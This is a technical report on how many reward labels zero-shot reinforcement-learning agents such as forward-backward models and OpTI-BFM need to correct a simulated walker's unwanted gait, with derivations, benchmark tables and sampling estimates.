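|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, standing | 822 | 902 | 890 |
| Walker, walking | 817 | 917 | 760 |
| Walker, running | 346 | 336 | 388 |
| Quadruped, standing | 924 | 287 | 815 |

The quadruped's score for standing fell from 924 to 287 when only the dataset changed. Too few labels cannot be the main cause, because offline TD3 also did poorly on every quadruped task with the Proto data, even with a reward on every transition. The data probably contained too little useful quadruped movement for either method to learn from.

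Later papers kept the figure of 10,000 or raised it. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data* (2023) defines the labelled set as at most 10,000 states, and *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the usual requirement only as a small number of labelled states. Rupf and colleagues call 50,000 states standard practice, which is five times the earlier figure.

Humanoid models use still larger sets. In *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025), Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues introduced FB-CPR, a forward-backward agent for a simulated humanoid whose training also rewards it for moving like the people in motion-capture recordings. It has 256 features, and they infer each task embedding from 100,000 states. They also replace the plain average with a weighted one,

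z ∝ E[exp(10·r(s))·r(s)·B(s)],

which Tirinzoni and colleagues found to work better than standard regression, probably because the stored behaviour was so diverse.

A state with a reward of 1 gets almost 300 times the weight of a state with a reward of 0.5. If only 1% of the 100,000 states have a reward near 1, about 1,000 labels carry most of the weight. This may be one reason for drawing so many states.

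Under this weighting, a state's weight depends on its whole reward, so the embeddings are no longer additive. The owner has to apply the formula to the complete corrected reward, although a program can still supply the old part of each label. The weighting also makes penalties much weaker. The product exp(10r)·r never falls below −0.037 but reaches about 22,000 at r = 1, so a penalty can stop a state from attracting z but can hardly make it push z away. That might be enough for the lurching walker, since the fast states with a low torso would drop out of the average, but a penalty of 10 would have practically the same effect as a penalty of 100.

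In *BFM-Zero*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a related model, also with 256 features, and ran it on a real Unitree G1 humanoid. Their settings list 400,000 samples for reward inference, about 8% of the stored transitions. A person would need 778 hours to label that many. The labels came from reward functions evaluated on simulator data, such as the robot's body height and velocity. The inference formula was a plain average, so rewards should combine additively. The robot did walk backwards with raised arms when they added the reward for moving backwards to the reward for raising the arms.

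Even with a set this large, inference could return different policies for different random subsets. In repeated simulations, the scores for one movement reward were fairly consistent, but a few of the scores for another were very poor. On the real robot, different subsets for the same arm-raising reward produced visibly different ways of raising the arms. This variety can be useful when any way of raising the arms is acceptable, but it is less welcome after a safety correction, when the owner wants to know which policy the robot will run.

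Li and colleagues conjecture that domain randomisation caused the poor scores. It varies masses, friction and other physical properties during training so that the policy copes with a real robot. This makes the stored data more varied and, they suggest, inference from a small subset more brittle. In the same tests, the deployable model scored 26% lower on reward tasks than an idealised version that trained without randomisation and had full information about the simulator. It was only 2% worse at following recorded motions, which requires no reward labels. Reward inference may explain part of this difference, but they point out that their rewards are also sparse, meaning zero in most states, so small errors in behaviour reduce the score more.

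The sampling formula predicts an error of only 3% for 400,000 labels if the reward lies inside the span, and an error that small makes occasional failures hard to explain. But a sparse reward probably lies mostly outside the span. If the 256 features captured 1% of the reward's mean square, the predicted error would be 25%.

### Reading 32 labels with a transformer

Functional reward encoding reduces the number of labels much further by training a network to infer the task. In *Unsupervised Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Functional Reward Encodings* (Frans, Park and colleagues, 2024), the network is a transformer that reads 32 states with their rewards, in any order, and outputs the task embedding.

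Pretraining uses randomly generated reward functions. A third of them reward reaching a particular state, a third are weighted sums of the state's variables, and a third are small random neural networks. The transformer takes each function's rewards at 32 stored states and compresses these state-reward pairs into z. A second network then predicts the function's reward at 8 other states from z alone, which it can do well only if z captures the function and not just the 32 examples. A penalty on the information in z discourages memorising the examples. After this training, a standard offline algorithm learns one policy for all the generated rewards, with z as an extra input.

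Frans and colleagues compared their agent with a forward-backward agent and a successor-feature agent on simulated tasks. They gave the other two agents 5,120 labels to be consistent with earlier work. Scores range from 0 to 100.

| Tasks | Functional encoding, 32 labels | Forward-backward, 5,120 labels | Successor features, 5,120 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in a maze, average | 52.8 | 25.8 | 11.8 |
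| Robot arm in a kitchen | 66 | 3 | 1 |
| Walker, reaching given states | 94 | 58 | 100 |
| Walker, moving at speed | 34 | 64 | 38 |
| Cheetah, reaching given states | 58 | 1 | 0 |
| Cheetah, moving at speed | 20 | 51 | 25 |

The averages over all the tasks were 57, 24 and 18. But on the walker's speed reward, which is the closest to the invented owner's, the forward-backward agent scored almost twice as much as the functional encoding. The agents also learned their policies differently, so we can't tell from the table how much of any gap is due to the labels.

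For goal-reaching rewards, Frans and colleagues made sure that the encoded states included the goal. Otherwise, 32 random states would almost never contain it, and the encoder would receive the same reward 32 times. On the walker, they also gave the encoder the body's horizontal speed, torso height and uprightness as extra inputs, because the benchmark's rewards depend on them.

The transformer needs few labels, but it lacks two properties of the linear formulas. One is additivity, because the transformer is a nonlinear function of the rewards. The labels can still be added, though. A person can judge the correction at 32 states, which takes about four minutes at 7 seconds each, and a program can add the old reward at each state before passing the totals to the encoder.

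Functional encoding also loses the guarantee that, with exact training, the agent has an optimal policy for every reward in the feature span. It can represent rewards that are not linear in any fixed features, but no theorem establishes which ones it handles well. In practice, how well it handles a reward depends on the invented rewards used in pretraining. When Frans and colleagues trained maze agents on goal-reaching rewards alone, the agents scored 66 at reaching goals but only 6.6 at moving in a given direction. Agents trained only on weighted sums scored 6 and 55.5 on the same two tasks, and agents trained on the full mixture scored 48.8 and 55.2. Rewards that resemble the expected tasks are easy to add before pretraining, but someone who discovers an error in a reward afterwards has to use the existing encoder.

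More labels cannot easily make up for a bad encoding, because the encoder always takes exactly 32 labelled states. The owner could encode several sets of 32 and compare the resulting policies. If they behave differently, the encoding is unstable. Human labels add another risk, because the encoder was trained on exact rewards, not to discount mistaken labels, and each label is one of only 32.

### Custom and necessity

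Neither paper shows how few labels the agent can use before its scores begin to fall. Touati and colleagues varied the number of features, the learning rate, the batch size and the way they sampled z during training, but they always used 10,000 labels. Frans and colleagues always used 32 labels for their own method and 5,120 for the others.

Researchers had little reason to look for that point, since the usual definition of the problem assumes that the reward function is known without uncertainty at test time. *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) identifies this as the framework's main assumption.

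Comparing the two papers is a rough substitute for testing different numbers of labels. Frans and colleagues ran their forward-backward agent with Touati and colleagues' code, on the same walking and running rewards. If their scale from 0 to 100 corresponds to raw scores from 0 to 1,000, the results compare as follows.

| Average over speed tasks | 10,000 labels (Touati and colleagues, range over three datasets) | 5,120 labels (Frans and colleagues) |
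|---|---|---|
| Walker | 57 to 63 | 64 |
| Cheetah | 50 to 58 | 51 |

Halving the number of labels did no visible harm. This is consistent with the sampling formula, which gives an error of 10% with 5,120 labels and 7% with 10,000. However, the two sets of experiments may have differed in other ways, and both used far more than the few hundred labels a person could supply in an hour. All the labels were also exact.

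The regression formulas therefore suggest that a correction the features represent well needs far fewer labels than is customary, about 100 if they are exact, or between 500 and a few thousand if they are human ratings, depending on how noisy the ratings are. Someone who can choose which states to label may need fewer still, which is the idea behind OpTI-BFM, Rupf and colleagues' method. If the correction lies mostly outside the span of the features, even 50,000 labels can leave a noticeable error in the part the agent can represent, and no number of labels will let it represent the rest.

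The owner can find out which case applies before spending days on labels. They can label 500 states, fit the weights on 300 of them and measure the error on the other 200. If a program produced the labels, and the error is large and hardly falls as more states are used for fitting, part of the correction lies outside the feature span. If people produced the labels, noise could also cause this result. To tell the two causes apart, the owner can get a second, independent rating of 100 of the states. Noise makes the two ratings of a state disagree, whereas a correction outside the span can leave a large error even when they agree.

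## Why corrections confined to rare states are harder

The walker's penalty applies to only 0.1% of the pretraining states, so a random sample contains very few affected states and can easily contain none. Better sampling helps the owner find these states, but even if the owner labelled every stored state correctly, 50 features might be unable to express a penalty on so small a set.

Low-torso states make up 0.1% of the pretraining data but 20% of the lurching policy's steps. Both inference formulas average over the data, so these states get a total weight of only 0.1%, even though whether the lurch is a good gait depends on them.

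### Finding the affected states

The torso is low in 0.1% of states, so the chance that n random states include none of these is 0.999ⁿ. A person can label 500 states in about an hour, at 7 seconds each, but there is a 61% chance that none of them has a low torso. In that case every label of the difference reward is zero, so the difference embedding is exactly zero and the walker keeps lurching. To have a 95% chance of including at least one state with a low torso, a person must label 2,995 states, which takes 5.8 hours.

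A good estimate takes far more labels. Under the plain average, the estimated difference embedding is −10/n times the sum of the B-vectors of the affected states in the sample. If those vectors are nearly alike, almost all the error comes from random variation in the number of affected states sampled. That number is about np, where p is the affected share of the data, and it varies by about √(np), so the relative error is about 1/√(np). Reducing it to 10% takes 100,000 labels, or 194 hours. It takes more if the B-vectors vary.

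The owner may not need such precision, because this error mostly changes the size of the penalty. With the three invented gaits, any penalty above 2.5 makes the upright run score higher than the lurch. If 3,000 labels contained one affected state instead of the expected three, the estimated penalty would be 3.3 instead of 10. That is still enough, as long as the features can express it.

A program can label every stored state, so rarity makes labeling expensive only when a person has to look at each state or when each answer from a vision-language model costs money.

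### Labelling only the suspects

The owner can avoid most of this work by having people label only the states that are likely to be affected. Suppose the correction concerns movements that alarm bystanders, which only people can judge, and that 0.1% of the stored states show such a movement, all of them among the 2% with the fastest arm movements. A program can select that 2%, and one in 20 of the selected states is affected. People can then find 100 affected states by labeling about 2,000, which takes 3.9 hours instead of 194. The filter must not leave out affected states, even if that means selecting many harmless ones.

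The labels now come from a different distribution than the formula assumes, so they need new weights. If ρ(s) is how common a state is in the pretraining data and q(s) how common it is among the states chosen for labelling, then

E_ρ[r(s)B(s)] = E_q[(ρ(s)/q(s))·r(s)B(s)].

For the filter, this means multiplying the average over the selected states by 0.02. Without that factor, the penalty would be 50 times too large compared with the old reward.

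To check for affected states that the filter missed, the owner could also label 500 states from the remaining 98% and add 0.98 times their average. Each of these labels carries 196 times the weight of a label from the filtered set. A single false alarm among them would count about twice as much as all the truly alarming states combined, so someone should recheck every state flagged in this group.

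Recordings of the faulty policy contain even more affected states. The lurching walker's torso is low in a fifth of its steps, so 500 frames from different recordings include about 100 with a low torso and take an hour to label. But the correct weights for these frames are unknown, because nobody has measured how much more common each state is under the lurch than in the data. An unweighted average would make the penalty about 200 times too large, and it would outweigh the reward for speed.

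Weights calculated from a forward-backward agent's estimate of the missing ratio would be unreliable. The estimate is F(s, a, z)·B(s′), which is meant to give the frequency of visits to s′ relative to the data. In *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues (2025) examined these values on two walker tasks. Many were negative, which is impossible for a frequency, and others were enormous. The owner can more safely use the flagged frames as search examples, finding stored states with similar joint positions and labeling those. The right factor is then the share of the stored data that the search returned.

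Least squares needs no such reweighting for a correction inside the feature span, but the sample still has to include affected states. The features can express the walker's penalty exactly only if some combination of them is zero in 99.9% of states. A random sample of 100 states is enough for an ordinary correction inside the span, but here it has a 90% chance of containing no state where that combination is nonzero. A sample without such a state gives no information about the combination's weight.

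If part of the correction lies outside the span, no weights fit every state. Least squares then leaves larger errors in the kinds of states that are rare in the sample to reduce errors in the common ones. A sample with extra low-torso states therefore gives different weights from a random sample, unless the owner multiplies each squared error by ρ(s)/q(s).

### How much of a rare penalty the features can express

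Even if the owner finds and correctly labels every affected state, the fitted penalty can still be much too small. The following bound is this report's own derivation. Like the earlier estimate of sampling error, it assumes that E[φφᵀ] is the identity matrix and that every feature vector φ(s) has a squared length of exactly 50.

The difference reward is −h in a share p of the pretraining states and zero elsewhere. Let m be the average feature vector of the affected states. The least-squares weights are

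w = E[φ(s)r(s)] = −hp·m,

so the fitted penalty at a state s is hp·(φ(s)·m). The vector φ(s) has length √50, and m cannot be longer, because it is an average of vectors of that length. Their dot product is therefore at most 50, which gives

fitted penalty ≤ 50p·h.

For the walker, 50p is 5%, so a penalty of 10 becomes at most 0.5. It reaches 0.5 at every affected state only if those states all have the same feature vector. More labels do not help, because the expectation in the formula already covers the whole pretraining distribution. The bound also applies to the forward-backward average, which is the same as least squares when the matrix is the identity.

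The correction then does not change the gait. With a penalty of 0.5 for each low-torso step, the lurch loses an average of 0.1 per step and scores 2.9, while the upright run scores 2.5. Even if the penalty applied to every step of the lurch and to none of the upright run, the two would only tie.

The ceiling rises with the number of features and the share of affected states. With 256 features it is about 26%, so the penalty could be as large as 2.56 and the lurch would score 2.49, which is just enough in the best case. With 50 features, a penalty on 2% of the data could keep its full size.

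Real features satisfy the two assumptions only approximately. Without those assumptions, the 50 in the bound becomes the largest value of φ(s)ᵀE[φφᵀ]⁻¹φ(s) among the affected states. Statisticians call this value for a state, up to a constant factor, its leverage. The value averages 50 over the data for any 50 linearly independent features, but it can be much higher in unusual states. If one feature marked a low torso, as in the two-feature example, the value would be at least 1,000 at low-torso states, and the agent could represent the penalty exactly. The owner can compute the leverage of a few low-torso frames before paying for any labels.

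The forward-backward guarantee of an optimal policy for every reward requires the model to match visit frequencies exactly, which 50 features cannot do for the walker's lurch. Under the same assumptions, if the model reproduces a policy exactly, the frequency with which that policy visits s, relative to the data, is f(s) = v·B(s). Since f is never negative and averages 1, |v|² = E[f²] is at most the largest value of f, which is itself at most √50·|v|. Together, these inequalities limit f to 50. Under any such policy, the walker therefore spends at most 5% of its (discounted) time with a low torso, compared with 20% in the lurch.

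### Raising or widening the penalty

An obvious response is to ask for a penalty of 200 instead of 10. At best, this restores the fitted penalty to 10 at the affected states, but it also multiplies the errors everywhere else. In that best case, the root mean square of the fitted correction over the whole dataset is

20 · 10 · 0.001 · √50 ≈ 1.4

per step. The affected states account for only 5% of its mean square. The other 95% falls on states that needed no correction, as penalties in some and bonuses in others. Since the lurch and the upright run differ by only 0.5 per step under the old reward, errors of this size could easily decide which gait the agent prefers.

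Adding extra low-torso states to a least-squares sample has the same effect if the owner leaves out the sample weights. Suppose half of the labels come from low-torso states and half from random ones, and all low-torso states share one feature vector. The unweighted fit looks successful because it reproduces 98% of the penalty's height, but it returns the same coefficients as a correctly weighted fit with a penalty of 196, so it makes the same errors in other states.

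The amount of harm depends on where the errors fall. A penalty that also covers postures just above the danger threshold may be harmless or even helpful. A penalty on ordinary running is harmful, and so is a bonus for an unrelated posture whose features happen to point away from those of a low torso.

The owner can also widen the correction by raising the height line until 1% of the pretraining states fall below it. The ceiling is then 50%, so a penalty of 10 could be fitted as a penalty of up to 5. With a fitted penalty of 5, the lurch, which is below the new line at least 20% of the time, would lose at least 1.0 per step and score at most 2.0. This works only if the upright run stays above the new line, and it changes what the owner is asking for. If that is unacceptable, the owner can improve the embedding by trial and error in the environment. A later section compares the resources this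 requires with those needed for fine-tuning.

A low fitted height matters less when the rare reward is the entire task. Touati and colleagues give the example of a ring of n states on which an agent can move left or right. Two features, the sine and cosine of the agent's position, are enough for optimal policies to reach any state on the ring. With 1,000 states, a reward at a single goal covers 0.1% of them, and its least-squares fit is a smooth wave with only 0.2% of the reward's height. The wave still peaks at the goal, so an agent that moves toward higher values gets there by the shortest route. The height is irrelevant because there is no other reward to outweigh. The walker's penalty has to outweigh an existing reward for speed, so good scores on goal-reaching benchmarks are little evidence of whether an agent can accept a correction of this kind.

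### Features for localised rewards

Research on zero-shot agents usually treats this problem as one of blurred rewards. Cetin, Touati and Ollivier (2024), in *Finer Behavioral Foundation Models via Auto-Regressive Features and Advantage Weighting*, explain that a forward-backward agent keeps the dominant patterns in the environment's dynamics, and that projecting a reward onto these patterns can remove spatial detail. They make the features depend on the task. The embedding consists of several groups of numbers, four or eight in their experiments. The agent computes the first group in the usual way,

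z₁ = E[r(s)B₁(s)],

and then uses it to choose the features for the next,

z₂ = E[r(s)B₂(s, z₁)],

and so on. If the first group places the reward in the top-left corner of a room, the later features can describe that corner in detail. Cetin and colleagues prove that two groups are enough, in theory, to represent any mapping from rewards to embeddings.

The gains were moderate. Scores for reaching goals with a simulated Jaco robot arm rose by 15% relative to ordinary features. Cetin and colleagues conclude that expressivity was not a key limiting factor in the environments they tested. But their benchmarks use whole tasks rather than small penalties added to an existing reward, so their conclusion may not carry over to the walker.

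The method also loses additivity because the later features depend on the reward, so the owner has to encode the whole corrected reward at once. The speed reward would then dominate the first group of numbers, and the later features would probably specialise in differences of speed, not in low torsos. Encoding the penalty alone would direct the later features towards low torsos, but the owner could not add the result to the old embedding.

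*Sparse-TD-JEPA* (Nakshbandi, An and Du, 2026) keeps the linear formula and changes how the agent learns its features. It starts from TD-JEPA, an agent that learns features by predicting its own future features. These features are dense, meaning most of the 50 numbers are active in every state. When fewer than 1% of the labels are nonzero, many features unrelated to the reward correlate with those few labels by chance. Least squares gives these features some weight too, which raises the fitted reward in states where it should be zero.

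Their remedy adds one line of code to pretraining. It rescales each state's feature vector to the fixed length √50 and penalises the sum of the absolute values of its components. Since the length is fixed, training can reduce this sum only by concentrating the vector in fewer components. Inference still uses ordinary least squares.

Nakshbandi and colleagues tested the agent on 65 tasks in 13 domains. Four domains come from the DeepMind Control Suite, which includes the walker and has a maximum return of 1,000. The other nine come from OGBench, a set of maze and robot-arm tasks scored by success rate.

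| | TD-JEPA | Sparse-TD-JEPA | Forward-backward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control Suite, average | 661 | 714 | 648 |
| Walker | 785 | 814 | 812 |
| OGBench, average | 38.0% | 48.4% | 39.0% |
| Large maze, navigation | 57.2% | 70.6% | 36.8% |
| Medium maze, exploratory data | 20.2% | 26.6% | 51.6% |
| Moving one cube | 34.2% | 46.0% | 49.6% |

The sparse version had a higher mean score than TD-JEPA in all 13 domains, and in nine of those domains it had the highest mean score of the nine methods. On the walker, its lead over the forward-backward agent was well within the margin of error.

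Nakshbandi and colleagues mapped the fitted reward in two of the mazes to see whether it had become sharper. It was high across nearly the whole room containing the goal when the features were dense, but peaked at the goal and fell off towards the walls when they were sparse. They also measured how well the fitted reward tracked the distance to the goal or, in the Control Suite, the true reward. Sparse features did significantly better in every domain except navigation in the large maze.

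The advantage of sparse features stayed roughly constant when Nakshbandi and colleagues varied the number of labelled states in the inference set from 10,000 up to each full dataset, with 20 random samples at each size. More labels reduce the error due to label noise but not the error of the best possible fit, so a constant gap points to features that fit the reward badly rather than to a shortage of labels. The experiment did not test inference sets small enough for a person to label in an afternoon, because the researchers deliberately started well above the range where least squares becomes unstable.

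A sharper reward can't fully explain the higher scores. In the large maze, success rose by 13.4 percentage points, although the fitted reward did not track distance significantly better. On a button puzzle, success rose from 15.6% to 22.0%, although neither agent's fitted reward tracked the measure of progress at all.

Sparse features probably would not recover the walker's full penalty. In an extreme case, every state activates exactly one of 50 features, and each feature is active in 2% of states. Nakshbandi and colleagues use a similar encoder in one of their proofs. Least squares then averages the reward within each group of states that share a feature. If all the low-torso states fall into one group, they make up a twentieth of it, so the whole group gets a penalty of 0.5, which equals the ceiling derived above.

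The errors would be much easier to tolerate, though. If the owner asked for a penalty of 200, the whole group would get a penalty of 10 and the other 98% of states would get no penalty. If the group consisted of low and nearly low postures, the walker would learn to keep its torso a little higher than necessary. With dense features, the same total error could be spread over every gait.

Larger networks may not raise the ceiling, because it depends on the number of features rather than the size of the network that computes them. Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues tested the original forward-backward agent and found that enlarging its networks did not measurably improve its overall scores, but switching to an attention-based design did. They did not measure how well the agent represented rare rewards.

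### Checking the fit where the correction applies

The average error over random states is almost useless for judging a fit to a rare correction. A fit that predicts zero everywhere is exactly right in 99.9% of the walker's states, and its root mean square error is only 0.32 on a penalty of 10. The held-out test on 500 random labels from the previous section would usually include at most one state with a low torso.

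The owner should therefore measure the error separately on affected and unaffected states. They could set aside 50 affected and 200 unaffected states from the targeted labels, fit the embedding on the rest with the correct weights, and compare the fitted penalty with the intended one in each group. The fitted reward is φ(s)·z for a successor-feature agent and B(s)ᵀE[BBᵀ]⁻¹z for a forward-backward agent, where z is the embedding before rescaling. Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues call the second expression the implicit reward.

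| Fitted penalty, held-out affected states | Fitted correction, held-out unaffected states | Probable cause |
|---|---|---|
| Near 10 | Near 0 | The features can express the correction |
| Far below 10, and equally low on the states used for fitting | Near 0 | The features cannot express it |
| Far below 10, but much higher on the states used for fitting | Scattered | Too few labels |
| Near 10 | Often large | An inflated penalty or missing weights |

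Comparing the held-out states with those used for fitting is essential, because least squares partly memorises its sample. With 500 random labels, one of them for a state with a low torso, the fit typically reproduces about 10% of the penalty at that state just because the state was in the sample. Under the assumptions of the bound, unlimited labels could reproduce at most half as much.

Di Ventura and colleagues divide the total error of a zero-shot agent into inference, reward and approximation errors, which roughly match the possible faults here. Too few labels cause an inference error, the only one of the three that more labels would reduce. Features that cannot represent the correction cause a reward error. If the fitted reward is right in both groups and the walker still lurches, the fault is probably an approximation error, in which the pretrained networks return a poor policy for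 a reward they represent well.

A fitted penalty well below 10 can still be enough. To check, the owner can average the fitted corrected reward over recordings of the lurch and of an acceptable gait, which takes no new labels. If the lurch still scores higher, the agent has no incentive to switch to the acceptable gait, however small the average error is. The correction is probably large enough if the acceptable gait scores higher, although the agent may prefer a third gait that nobody recorded.

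### Corrections that are not state rewards

Some corrections fail all these tests because no reward for single states can express them. Suppose the owner wants to penalise the walker only when its torso stays low for more than a second. The walker's state contains positions and velocities, but not how long the torso has been low. The same state may therefore be penalised in one recording and not in another, so the labels contradict each other and look like noise. Adding a timer to the state would make the correction an ordinary reward, but the pretrained networks have no input for a timer, so the agent would have to be pretrained again.

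Other corrections concern the behaviour as a whole. If the owner accepts a low torso in up to 10% of steps, the best mix of the two running gaits is half lurching and half running upright, with an average speed of 2.75. No fixed penalty makes the agent prefer this mix. It prefers to lurch all the time if the penalty is below 2.5 and to run upright all the time if it is above 2.5. At exactly 2.5, it has no preference between the two gaits or any mix of them.

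Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues (2026) study objectives of this second kind in *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities*. An ordinary reward gives each policy a score that is linear in how often the policy visits each state. They allow any differentiable function of these frequencies, so an objective can reward exploring as evenly as possible, reward matching a given distribution of states, or steeply penalize any excess over 10%. In their simplest example, there is one state with two actions, and the agent should use both equally often. An ordinary forward-backward agent may contain only policies that always choose the same action, in which case no embedding achieves this.

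Bagatella and colleagues therefore have their agent also learn policies that act partly at random. The embedding's direction still represents a reward, and its length, between 0 and 1, sets how random the policy is. A length of 0 gives uniformly random actions, and a length near 1 gives almost deterministic ones. They prove that, with exact training, some embedding comes arbitrarily close to the optimum for any differentiable objective of this kind. The proof does not give a formula for that embedding, so the agent has to search for it by trying many embeddings and estimating from the learned visit frequencies how well each one meets the objective.

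This lets the owner replace thousands of labels with one formula, such as average speed minus a steep penalty on any time beyond 10% that the walker spends low. The formula still has to refer to something the agent can measure, so the owner must define "low" with recorded variables or labelled examples. The search also relies on visit frequencies the agent has learned only approximately, and the agent must have been pretrained this way from the start. The method does not help with the one-second rule, because visit frequencies do not record the order in which the walker visits states.

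## Letting the agent choose which states to have labelled

Random sampling and filters both need a store of recorded states and, if the error is rare, some idea of where to look for it. OpTI-BFM, a method Rupf and colleagues presented at ICLR in 2026, needs neither. The agent acts in its environment, receives a reward label for each state it reaches, and uses the labels so far to decide how to act next. Only the task embedding changes, while the pretrained networks stay fixed.

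### How OpTI-BFM works

The agent keeps a running least-squares estimate of the reward's weights,

ẑ = V⁻¹ Σ φ(sᵢ)rᵢ, with V = λI + Σ φ(sᵢ)φ(sᵢ)ᵀ,

where the sums run over all the states labelled so far. The small constant λ makes the inverse exist even before the first label arrives. The matrix V records which combinations of features the agent has observed, and how often. If each feature marked one region of the environment, V would simply list the number of visits to each region, as *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* points out.

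Around this estimate lies a confidence ellipsoid, the set of weights z that are still plausible given the labels:

(z − ẑ)ᵀV(z − ẑ) ≤ β².

The ellipsoid is narrow in directions that the agent has measured often and wide in the others. The constant β sets its overall size.

The agent then chooses its next embedding optimistically. For each candidate z, it computes the highest return that the policy π_z could earn under any weights in the ellipsoid, which works out as

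ψ(s, z)·ẑ + β√(ψ(s, z)ᵀV⁻¹ψ(s, z)).

The first term is the return expected under the current estimate. The second is a bonus for policies that would pass through states whose rewards are still uncertain. In practice, the agent draws 128 candidates from an ellipsoid twice as wide (with 2β in place of β), picks the one with the highest total, and follows it for one step. It receives a label for the state it reaches, updates ẑ and V, and chooses again. If a policy scored highly only because of its bonus, the new labels shrink the bonus and the agent switches to another policy.

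A variant based on Thompson sampling, a method for balancing exploration against reward, skips the search over candidates. It treats ẑ and V⁻¹ as the mean and covariance of a normal distribution, draws one embedding from it and follows the corresponding policy. Early draws vary widely, but later ones cluster around ẑ.

Neither version needs much computation. On an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, a step took 3.6 milliseconds with the optimistic rule and 2.8 with Thompson sampling, compared with 0.8 for running a fixed policy. All three are fast enough to control a robot 50 times per second.

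### Experiments on whole tasks

Rupf and colleagues tested the method on forward-backward agents with 50 features in three simulated environments, Walker, Cheetah and Quadruped, with four tasks each. They trained three agents per environment from different random seeds. As a reference, they used the policy each agent returned with an embedding computed from 50,000 labelled states. OpTI-BFM began with no information about the task and matched this reference within five episodes, or 5,000 labelled steps. Thompson sampling did noticeably worse on Cheetah. LoLA, a trial-and-error search that does not use the linear link between features and rewards, improved more slowly.

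The reference policy probably didn't need 50,000 labels, so this result does not show that acting saves nine labels out of ten. For a reward inside the feature span, about 100 exact labels on random stored states should be enough. A warm-start experiment also suggests that a small number of random labels is useful. When Rupf and colleagues gave OpTI-BFM some randomly chosen labelled states from the pretraining data before it began to act, its initial performance rose quickly with the number of states. They also chose β separately for each environment by comparing returns on the test tasks. An owner would need more labelled episodes to do the same, although the results varied little with β.

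The choice of states made a difference. Rupf and colleagues fitted embeddings by ordinary least squares to the first states each method collected. The states from OpTI-BFM gave better policies than those collected by running random embeddings. OpTI-BFM's advantage over RND, an exploration method that ignores the task, was smaller and less consistent.

In another test, a four-legged robot had to reach one cell of a maze and stay there, and the reward was zero everywhere else. OpTI-BFM explored the whole maze, found the cell and performed nearly as well as the reference within a few episodes. Rupf and colleagues had enlarged the goal to fill the cell because the original target was hard to hit during online learning.

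The method also tolerated noisy labels, though it converged more slowly as the noise grew. With noise ten times the size of the largest reward, progress remained slow even after β was adjusted.

Other experiments from 2026 suggest that the five-episode figure does not hold in general. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* derives nearly the same optimistic rule and tests it on a 9 × 9 grid with nine features. The agent needed 100 to 150 noisy labels to find the best policy, more than the 81 needed to label every cell once. Grigsby and colleagues used OpTI-BFM's online inference on another 9 × 9 grid, where each cell had its own random reward, and performance had only just levelled off after six episodes of 80 steps. A longer search is plausible there because the reward consists of 81 unrelated numbers, compared with nine on the first grid.

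Grigsby and colleagues also built a hybrid agent that learns partly from training rewards and has a separate exploration mode. When rewards were sparse, exploring first and then exploiting the estimate worked better than leaving exploration mode off. One of their experiments is close to the invented walker. They trained the hybrid on 10,000 walkers with randomly varied bodies, using only the benchmark's reward for walking, then tested it on unseen bodies with new rewards, including one for crouching with the torso between 0.6 and 0.9 metres high. With online inference, performance on the new rewards kept improving well beyond the two episodes per trial used in training. So an agent can learn from its own labelled steps that torso height matters, at least when height is the main part of the reward. However, online inference failed on five unseen robot-arm tasks.

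### Asking for fewer labels

OpTI-BFM normally receives a label at every step, but a person cannot label states as fast as a robot reaches them. A robot running at 50 steps per second takes 5,000 steps in under two minutes, while a person who needs 7 seconds per label would take almost ten hours to label those steps.

One solution is to update the embedding only between episodes. The robot runs for an episode, then waits while somebody labels the recording. Rupf and colleagues found that this version improved more slowly per episode but eventually reached the same performance.

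They also tested an agent that requests a label only if it would shrink the ellipsoid enough. For a new state with features φ, the shrinkage is

Δ = log(1 + φᵀV⁻¹φ),

and the agent asks for the reward only if Δ reaches a threshold κ. A state much like those already labelled has a small Δ, so the agent passes through it without asking. On the easier tasks, this variant performed about as well as the original with roughly a tenth of the labels. At the same ratio, almost ten hours of labelling would become one. In exchange, the agent needed more episodes to collect a given number of labels, and a higher threshold strengthened both effects.

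This exchange is worthwhile in a simulator, where extra episodes cost almost nothing. On a real robot, they cause wear, require supervision and may lead to falls. An owner who pays for labels and episodes separately would have to choose κ according to their relative prices.

The formula for Δ uses a state's features but not its reward, so the owner can record a whole episode before labelling anything. A program then selects the frames to label, adding each one to V before choosing the next, and a person labels only those. Rupf and colleagues did not test this combination of selective requests and updates between episodes, but the formulas allow it.

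### What the regret bound guarantees

Rupf and colleagues also prove a limit on what the agent loses while it learns. They measure the loss as regret, which is the total return the agent would have earned over n episodes with the right embedding from the start, minus the return it did earn. For an agent with d features, the expected regret is at most

Õ(d√n),

where Õ hides constants and logarithmic factors. The average loss per episode therefore falls roughly as 1/√n, so four times as many episodes halve it.

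As long as the true weights lie inside the ellipsoid, the optimistic value of the chosen policy is at least as high as the true value of the best policy. The agent's loss in an episode is then at most the gap between the chosen policy's optimistic and true values, which is at most twice the exploration bonus. A large bonus means that the policy visits poorly measured states, and visiting them shrinks later bonuses, so the sum of the bonuses grows only as √n.

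The proof assumes that the successor features are exact, that each policy is optimal for its embedding, and that the reward is a linear combination of the features plus random noise. It also assumes that the agent finds the exact maximum of the optimistic value, that features and weights have bounded length, and that the embedding changes only between episodes. The version that updates the embedding at every step did better in the experiments, but the proof does not cover it.

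Real agents violate the first assumptions, so Rupf and colleagues derive a weaker bound. Let ζ be the largest error of the best linear fit to the reward at any state, and ξ the largest error in the successor features. Then the regret is at most

Õ(d√n) + ζ·Õ(nd) + ξ·Õ(n√(dn)).

The second term grows in proportion to the number of episodes, so the bound allows for a loss in every episode that further labelling cannot remove. The third term grows faster still, but this does not imply that the agent keeps getting worse. Because the return of each episode is bounded, actual regret can grow at most linearly in the long run, so the bound eventually exceeds the largest possible regret and no longer guarantees anything.

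The guarantee may be useless from the start when the penalty is rare. ζ is the error in the worst state, so it can be large even though the penalty affects only 0.1% of the data. If the features reduce a penalty of 10 to 0.5, as the ceiling derived earlier allows, ζ is 9.5.

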